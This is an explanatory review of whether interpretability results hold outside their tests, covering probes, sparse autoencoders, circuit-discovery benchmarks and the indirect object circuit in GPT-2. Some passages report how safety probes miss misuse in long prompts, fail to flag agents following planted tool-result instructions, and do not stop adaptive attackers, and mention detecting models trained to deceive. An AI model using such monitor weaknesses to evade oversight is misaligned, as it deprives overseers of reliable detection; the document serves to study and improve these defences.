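# Whether interpretability findings hold outside the tests that produced them

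## What it means for a finding to hold outside its test

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network and to turn the answer into something people can use, such as a misuse detector or an explanation that a doctor can read. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its procedures from data, and the developers mostly do not know what those procedures are. Researchers usually first check a claim about these procedures on material they control, such as invented prompts, curated datasets, or a model in which they have planted a flaw. A claim that holds on this material sometimes fails elsewhere.

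In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a simple detector that reads the internal state of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 13.69% of these requests in short prompts, but 99.13% when they were inside very long prompts padded with whole code repositories.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. A result on one test set does not meet this standard.

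### What researchers look for inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The activation for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run labelled prompts through the model, store the activations from one layer, and fit the probe to predict the label. In use, a score above a chosen threshold triggers a safeguard. The Gemini detector is a probe, and it takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations while processing the prompt. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects a correlation. A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones does not establish that the model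 uses the difference.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, two-layer network that needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a few active features from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from them. People try to name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which a single feature tracked the answers to a standard grammar-judgement task more accurately than the dataset's official labels.

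*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines circuits as sparse subgraphs of a model's computational graph that explain how the model carries out a specific behaviour. For example, one small network learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number using Fourier transforms, and the components that perform this calculation are its circuit for that task.

Researchers often test a proposed circuit with activation patching, in which they replace an internal value and observe how the output changes. For example, they run the model on "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is", then rerun the France prompt with one activation swapped in from the Italy run. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the swapped activation mattered for telling the two countries apart. This test doesn't show which components make the answer a city, because both prompts call for one.

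Feature attribution assigns each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. "Feature" here means an input, such as a column in a table, not an SAE's internal feature. For a model that scores card transactions for fraud, the attribution methods SHAP and LIME might indicate that a mismatch between billing and shipping address raised the fraud score and a long account history lowered it.

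### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose a detector scores ten prompts, five of them attacks. The attacks score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the harmless prompts score 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.35, the detector flags every attack and one harmless prompt. Its false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses, is 0%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 20%. An operator who can tolerate no false positives has to set the threshold above 0.9, which lowers the false positive rate to 0% but raises the false negative rate to 100%.

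AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, leaves the threshold out. It is the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless prompt, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of an attack and S⁻ the score of a harmless prompt. The ten prompts make 25 such pairs, and the attack has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80 wherever the operator puts the threshold. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

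*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a paper on probes for faulty tool calls, recommends AUROC for comparing models because it does not depend on how common the target cases are. This is an advantage for comparison, but someone running the detector also needs to know how many false alarms to expect for each real case, which does depend on how common those cases are. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a false positive rate of 20% means about 200 false alarms for each attack.

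The ten-prompt case resembles a real result. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used a probe to monitor an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) after it had processed tool results containing planted instructions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction in at least one of ten attempts. Gao labels the sample insufficient because the design called for 40 such cases.

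Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar effect with 500 prompts from one family of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On Llama-2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for this family, but it caught 11.4% of the prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the prompts scored just below the stricter threshold, which the AUROC does not show.

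The rates also depend on what counts as one case. Gao points out that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step becomes a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401). A monitor can therefore stay within its false-alarm limit per message and still far exceed it per task.

### What can change between test and use

Inputs are the most obvious thing that can change outside a test, and they can change in subtler ways than prompt length. Even the name people give to something inside a network can depend on which texts they looked at. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave the same internal directions dramatically different meanings when the examples came from different datasets. They also report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests,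 while SAEs trained on chat data have one.

The model may change too. A probe's weights fit the activations of one network, so updating that network can make the probe out of date. Circuits raise a more basic problem, which is how to tell which parts of a circuit's description in one model apply to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory for deciding this.

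A test can also differ from real use in how the behaviour arose. Researchers testing a lie detector need examples of lies, and the quickest way to get them is to instruct or train a model to lie. A model that came to deceive through ordinary training might do so through different internal mechanisms, and success in the test would then be weak evidence that the detector works on that model. Many researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory fruit fly. Sharkey and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any network that many groups study in depth. They warn that work on toy models or selected subtasks can favour methods that fail in settings that matter more for safety.

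Changing the task or the measure of success can reverse a result even when the tool stays the same. An earlier study concluded that explanations made professional fraud analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, ran a new version with the same analysts. Among other changes, they used the real fraud rate of 15% instead of an artificial 50%, and measured lost revenue instead of correct answers. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. Detectors also depend on such choices. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This suits a service where nearly all requests are harmless, but might be a bad choice for a hospital.

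Finally, the result may have a different reader outside the test. Studies of explanations often recruit crowd workers, and Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that testing on them does not show how an expert would use the same explanation. The reader may also be an AI agent carrying out an audit, and a tool that helps a patient researcher may be of little use to the agent.

### Four kinds of claim

The field has no settled vocabulary for the different things people conclude from an interpretability result. The division below is a working one.

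| The claim is about | Typical form | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| The network | It computes X on these inputs | Held-out predictions and interventions such as patching |
| A detector | It catches X at this rate in this population | Both error rates at a fixed threshold, on cases from that population |
| A user | People decide better with it | A comparison of decisions with and without it |
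| A system | It is safe enough to deploy | All of the above where relevant, plus the other safeguards, the cost of a miss and the behaviour of attackers |

In a medical experiment, success on one kind of test gave little evidence of success on another. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45%). Basu and colleagues then tried to use this internal information to correct the answers. Pushing the activations along a direction associated with correct detections, at the highest strength they tried, fixed 19 of the 79 misses but reversed 4 of the 65 correct detections. Amplifying the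 SAE features linked to hazards had no effect.

A network can carry information that its answers do not reflect, and finding that information does not provide a way to correct the answers. Basu and colleagues put the gap between the information and the answers at 53 percentage points, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which measures something different.

The claim about the network is less secure than 0.982 suggests. A single physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. The physician's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the patients' half contained 188 of the 256 benign cases. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83, so some of the probe's success may come from the style of the text.

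The experiment also does not show how well a detector would work in a clinic. Hazards made up 36% of the pooled cases but only 6% of the real messages, so a threshold chosen on the pool could produce a very different balance of true and false alarms in practice. No clinician made a decision with the probe's help, so the claim about users remains untested.

Gao divides the claims about detectors more finely. The weakest is that a probe can read some property from the activations, and good ranking on held-out cases is enough to support it. A stronger claim is that the probe adds something to a competitive monitor that has only the text visible at the same moment. The strongest is that the probe works as an alarm. Supporting that claim requires a threshold fixed in advance, enough independent cases, and a check that the false-alarm rate holds on new data. Of the four settings Gao examined, two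 supported the middle claim, two supported only the weakest, and none supported the strongest.

Even a probe that detects misuse well does not establish that the system using it is secure. Google drew on the findings of Kramár and colleagues to put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, but the same researchers report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

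### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation

The question of matching evidence to claims goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which argues that people need explanations from a machine when they cannot fully specify the problem. Safety is one example, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. The question of transfer is therefore hard to avoid, since an explanation that held only for tested scenarios would not help with the ones nobody had listed.

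"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) criticized researchers of the time for mostly judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation.

In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers score an explanation without human subjects, using a formal proxy for quality such as how few features it contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once human experiments had validated the class of model in question.

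In human-grounded evaluation, people perform simplified tasks. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation).

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who will use it, on the task it is meant for, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to include human-written explanations as a baseline. They also expected the user's background to matter. A domain expert may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may care mainly about whether decisions are made ethically.

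Their rule for choosing among the levels was that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". They still saw a use for the cheaper tests, and hoped to learn which stand-ins predict success in which applications. They imagined a large table of real tasks against methods, from which researchers could extract the common factors. Every cell would require its own study in a real application, which they acknowledged would be expensive.

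Early evidence gives little support to the hope that simple tests would predict real use. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether the same explanations helped people with an actual task. Nine years after the original proposal, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, still argue that what the field lacks is evaluation criteria, not new methods. They want researchers to judge findings by the concrete decisions those findings make possible outside interpretability research. A more radical criticism, which draws on the philosophical thesis of situated knowledge, holds that every evaluation requires a specified user and purpose.

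Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote about explanations, which are meant for a human reader. A detector that blocks requests automatically has no such reader, so the closest equivalent to an application-grounded test is to run it at a fixed threshold on the traffic it will receive in use.

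## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Researchers can't check a claim about how a network computes something the way they count an attack detector's errors, by reading the prompts and deciding which ones were attacks. If a method attributes a language model's addition to a particular set of components, researchers have no known correct answer to compare that with, because the model learned its procedure from data. Circuits that researchers found by hand are a poor substitute because they may be incomplete or wrong.

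In a known-answer test, researchers build a mechanism into a network, run the method on that network, and check the result against what they built. Some plant a behaviour, as in the model organisms used to test auditing tools. Others plant an algorithm or a set of features, which gives them a much more detailed answer to check against.

### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. At each position in a text, one example program outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x", so its output at the end of "xacx" is 2/4.

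The user writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on one token at a time ("is this an x?") corresponds to an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. An operation that moves information between positions ("average this over the text so far") corresponds to an attention head. Tracr then works in six steps:

1. Turn the program into a graph with one node per operation.
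2. Work out which values each operation could produce.
3. Translate each operation into a block of weights, using a hand-built library.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each runs after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the activations, so that no two overlap.
6. Write out the final weight matrices.

The "x" program becomes a model with four layers, two of which do nothing. One MLP layer marks each "x", and one attention head averages the marks. A method for finding circuits should return only those two components.

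Most of a Tracr model's weights are zero, and its variables never share directions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions (superposition). Lindner and colleagues tried to make Tracr models more realistic by training a compression of their activations. The "x" model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. It seemed to have learned a different encoding for each token's target position. The compressed model was more realistic, but the researchers no longer knew in advance exactly how it worked.

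### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to get more realistic weights and keep the key. They used a Tracr model as a blueprint and trained a new transformer to follow it, having chosen in advance which components should carry out each step. The training penalised three things:

- **Wrong outputs.** The network has to do the task.
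- **Mismatched swaps.** The researchers apply activation patching to a circuit component and make the same swap in the blueprint. The two outputs should agree.
- **Work outside the circuit.** They make the same kind of swap in a component that is not part of the circuit. The output should not change.

They added the third penalty themselves. Without it, a network can do well on the other two while components outside the planned circuit do part of the computation, which makes the answer key wrong. The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The other contains a simplified circuit for the indirect object task, in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

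Suppose a network has 40 connections between components and the planted circuit uses 8 of them. A discovery method returns 10 connections, 6 of them from the circuit. It has missed 2 and wrongly included 4, so its recall is 6/8 = 75% and its precision is 6/10 = 60%. Ten connections picked at random would include 2 from the circuit on average. Accuracy would be misleading here, because the method classifies 34 of the 40 connections correctly (85%), but a method that returned nothing would still classify 32 correctly (80%).

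Most methods give each connection an importance score and let the user choose the cut-off. Gupta and colleagues therefore reported AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank the circuit's connections above the others across all cut-offs. They compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which judged the methods against circuits found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly. A refined version that averages gradients over several steps (EAP-IG) did not differ significantly from ACDC.

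### MIB

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) moved the comparison to ordinary language models (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small). The circuit-finding tasks are the indirect object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions. Part of the test data is private. For the indirect object task, the private part contains names and objects that are not in the public training or test data.

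These models come without an answer key, so MIB substitutes faithfulness. The researchers keep a proposed circuit C intact, replace everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt, and compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the model's scores for two candidate answers, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If the difference is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 4 for the circuit, then f = 3/4.

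A circuit can score well simply by being large. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and compute the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here k is the proportion of connections kept, and a CMD of 0 is the best result. Values above 10% make up nine tenths of the range of k, so a good CMD is weak evidence about the very small circuits that a person could read.

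A version of EAP-IG did best on average. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.00, against 0.75 for random circuits, and on the harder science questions it was 0.22. MIB also includes one network with a planted circuit for the indirect object task, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of test:

| Method | Planted network, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, CMD (lower is better) |
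|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching, which measures every connection's effect instead of estimating it, had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than chance on the planted network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its long runtime, which forced them to use fewer examples, may have lowered its scores in some settings. They also note that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Whatever the cause, the two columns would lead someone to choose different methods.

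MIB's other track concerns single variables instead of whole circuits. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Researchers take the activations that supposedly hold the carry and replace them with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If those activations do hold the carry, the answer should drop from 42 to 32.

The best method in this track was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the hypothesised variable to learn directions in the activations. In one test, the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. In Gemma-2, swaps along the DAS directions gave the predicted output 77% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63% for swaps of selected ordinary activation dimensions and 51% for swaps of selected SAE features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than untransformed dimensions for this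 purpose.

No method convincingly found the carry in addition. Results were at chance for Gemma-2 and showed only faint signs of success for Llama-3.1. The methods may have failed, or the models may not add by carrying. Testing the methods on a network with a planted carry would have settled which explanation was right.

Other teams have since improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both helped in finding circuits. Non-linear methods brought substantial gains in finding single variables.

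### SAEBench and its audit

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are harder to test this way because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. One SAE's features can't be used as the right answers for another either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

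*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used eight indirect measures instead. In sparse probing, for example, a classifier has to recognise a concept from one or a few SAE features. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researchers train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, delete the SAE features linked to gender, and check whether the confusion goes away. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they delete the features that matter most for one category and check whether classifiers for the other categories still work.

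Karvonen and colleagues trained and scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, led on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity, despite being slightly worse at reconstructing activations. Most earlier work had judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that improving this does not reliably improve practical performance. The Matryoshka advantage on spurious correlation removal (SCR) appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

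Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, then audited six of its measures. The audit included a known-answer test for three of them, using artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made by mixing 16,384 known features. Because the features were known, Chanin could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them and could also construct a perfect SAE.

At its standard setting, SCR scored the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's standard score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE could have learned. For SAEs trained on a real language model, SCR and TPP scores at the largest setting fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

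SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had led, so that result is weaker than it first looked. Small differences between SAEs are also hard to trust. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each, a different variant won with each seed on nine of the 34 scores. The most reliable measure was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

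The artificial features have no meaning in English, so this audit could not check automatic interpretability scores against a known answer, and those scores need a different kind of control.

### Controls with random weights

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and computed the maps again. Maps from plain gradients changed, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed much the same even when the network's higher layers were random. A map that stays the same can't explain what those layers learned, however sensible it looks. This is only a minimal test, since a map that changes could still highlight the wrong pixels.

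Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs by training them on Pythia models of many sizes, including both trained models and models with random weights. They then gave the SAE features automatic interpretability scores. A language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and a language model uses that description to predict which unseen texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. In many settings, SAEs from the trained models and the random models had similar scores.

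A likely explanation for this result is that a random network's activations still depend on the input tokens, even though the network has learned nothing, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe. The control shows that a high average score is not enough to conclude that the SAE has found something the model learned to compute, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend routine random baselines, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

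Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the model. According to Chanin's summary, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random features matched trained SAEs on automatic interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Where this happens, the score is not evidence that training improved the SAE.

These controls matter because researchers still use the scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a language model designed to have readable neurons, reports an average automatic interpretability score of 0.866 across 100 of those neurons. A conventional dense model scored 0.565, a dense model of the same width scored 0.667, and guessing would score 0.5. Given the result of Heap and colleagues, the natural comparison is the same architecture with random weights. Even a score well above that baseline would not establish what the neurons do. Joshi, Mueller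 and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, point out that a successful description predicts when a feature is active but does not confirm that the feature has any causal role.

### How much a planted answer proves

The main argument for known-answer tests is that they can show that a method doesn't work. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't recover circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results in the largest models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar case for SAEs. Their data contains exactly the kind of features that SAEs assume, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. They found that one design, Matching Pursuit, failed because it reconstructed the activations better without learning the true features.

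This argument assumes that planted mechanisms are easier to find than learned ones. That is usually plausible, since an InterpBench network does one small task and a language model does thousands. But planting can also create difficulties. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until the swap tests gave perfect results. They think the small gradients could explain why plain EAP did badly. The same method was competitive on MIB's ordinary models, so its poor results on InterpBench may reflect how the researchers planted the circuits.

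The finding that a perfect SAE ranked below flawed ones is harder to dismiss, because a measure of SAE quality should not produce that ranking on any data. The details still depend on the data, since Chanin found that the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the artificial features.

A method's success on these tests is weaker evidence than its failure, because the planted circuits are cleaner than anything researchers expect in a language model. Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their comparison because the networks had too few features to test them properly. Training also discouraged components outside the circuit from affecting the output, but only on inputs from the task, so they may matter on other inputs. Some of these components did affect the output when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping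 them. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

There is little evidence on whether a high rank in any of these benchmarks predicts usefulness. The measures in SAEBench don't agree well with one another. Chanin found an average rank correlation of 0.44 between them when the SAEs were very different, and 0.08 when they were variants of one design. Chanin also cites studies in which simpler methods beat SAEs at practical tasks, including plain logistic regression for classification and prompting for changing a model's behaviour. These results suggest that the benchmarks overstate how useful SAEs are in general, but they don't show whether the best-ranked SAE is more useful than the worst. Nobody appears to have tested whether the rankings in MIB or SAEBench hold when the methods are used for a real job, such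 as auditing a deployed model.

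## The indirect object identification circuit on new prompts

A researcher can also test a circuit by changing only the wording of the prompts, with the same model and task. A well-studied example is the circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. MIB and InterpBench both use this task.

### The circuit and its algorithm

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects to make prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small scored the right name (here "Mary") higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

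Working backwards from the output, they looked for the attention heads responsible. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and they claim that it carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", where they attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Previous token heads and induction heads together produce a similar signal by a different mechanism. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use the signal to reduce the attention that name mover heads give to "John", and the name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

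The other two groups fit the algorithm less well. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right answer. Backup name mover heads take over the copying if the ordinary name movers are missing, so removing all the ordinary ones reduced the preference for "Mary" by only 5%.

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that had the same template but three unrelated names. The average difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John" was 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit, or 87% of the full model's difference.

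The circuit did worse on a harder test in "Interpretability in the Wild", which removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and searched for the removals that made the two differ most. The largest difference was 3.09, nearly as big as the original effect. So the circuit left out parts that the model could use, even on the templates used to find it.

The algorithm led to one good prediction about new prompts. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and GPT-2 gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. But the algorithm should have done far worse than GPT-2 when both names were repeated, because ruling out both leaves no answer.

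### Prompts that repeat both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on two variants of such prompts. The first adds "Mary was happy" before the final sentence, and the second also adds "Mary sat on a bench". On the second variant, a circuit that suppressed the most frequent name would output "John".

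They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average difference between the scores for the right and wrong names:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model's preference for "Mary" weakened but did not disappear. The original circuit's preference stayed strong, and with three Marys it was 2.6 times the model's. The circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behavior, so it was unfaithful here even though its answers were right.

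Nainani and colleagues attribute this surprising result to the test procedure. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a path into the duplicate token heads, because no other word mattered on the original prompts. The faithfulness test removes every path outside the circuit. On the new prompts, this also removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated, so the circuit always suppresses "John" and always gets the right answer. They call this S2 hacking, after the second occurrence of the subject. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much.

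They then looked for circuits that match what the full model does on the new prompts. All 26 heads and 110 connections of the original circuit reappeared. The new circuits needed 10 extra connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third, and their faithfulness was about 0.77 and 0.79. Some of this overlap comes from the method, since they started with the original circuit and added paths to it. But they also measured the effects of heads across the whole model, and the same heads had the largest effects.

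The circuit's components carry over well to the new prompts, but the explanation of what they do carries over only partly. Name movers still copy names and S-inhibition heads still suppress them. The three-step algorithm is now incomplete, however, because the model detects two repeated names and the algorithm has no step for favoring one of them.

As a partial explanation, Nainani and colleagues found that two S-inhibition heads attend mainly to "John" even in the full model, and that one previous token head attends mostly to whichever name came first. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, which one would not expect from the algorithm. They leave the rest of the mechanism to future work.

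### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

S2 hacking is an extreme case of a wider problem with ablation, which deletes or replaces parts of a network to see what the rest can do. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the indirect object circuit with several reasonable variations of the original procedure. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When the circuit was defined by connections at specific word positions, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing heads at every position lowered the score, as did using activations from a single altered prompt instead of an average.

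The percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 for the full model, and 2 and 2 for the circuit. Averaging first gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the per-prompt percentages instead. They also found that these percentages varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average 87% and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

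The choice of ablation can even change the right answer in a known-answer test. In the Tracr model that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, one connection carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input therefore changes nothing, which implies that the connection is not part of the circuit, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, which implies that it is. An earlier study had searched for circuits by swapping but scored the results against the circuit defined by zeroing. Once Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, and adapted the methods to work on connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

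### Circuits for other tasks and in larger models

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits often transfer between wordings of a task in only one direction. It tested circuits from one variant of a task on other variants, in three models including Qwen2.5-7B. A transfer failed if the circuit from the other variant was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. Those 7 included indirect object prompts in all three models.

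The overlap in connections was a poor guide to which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. The high overlap that Nainani and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than a direct test on the new prompts would be.

Two papers on subject-verb agreement report results that appear to conflict. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) identified the important connections in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a single agreement circuit was 81% to 88% sufficient on most altered versions of a template, compared with 83% on the original. Its sufficiency dropped when an adverb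 came just before the verb to be predicted.

These results may be compatible, because a model with redundant parts could rely more heavily on different connections for different templates while one larger circuit still works for all of them. The backup name movers are an example of such redundancy.

A circuit can also be useful without being a full explanation. *RESCUE* (2026) located components that contribute to recurring reasoning errors in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then removed them on reworded problems without retuning. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error type, by an average of 15 percentage points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. The gains ranged from 8 to 66 points, so a repair that works on one set of problems may help much less on another.

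### Predicting behavior on unseen inputs

All these studies apply a known circuit to new prompts and observe the results. A harder test is to use findings on old inputs to predict a model's behavior on new ones.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. A model could check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or that they nest properly. The rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", and the researchers kept all such strings out of training.

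They then looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, and 68% of those that followed the rule had such a head.

On models left out of the fitting, the presence of this head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85. The training settings alone, such as the number of layers, predicted it better (0.95). But when the held-out models had a combination of settings absent from the fitting data, the settings predicted the rule barely better than chance (0.54), while the head still helped (0.73).

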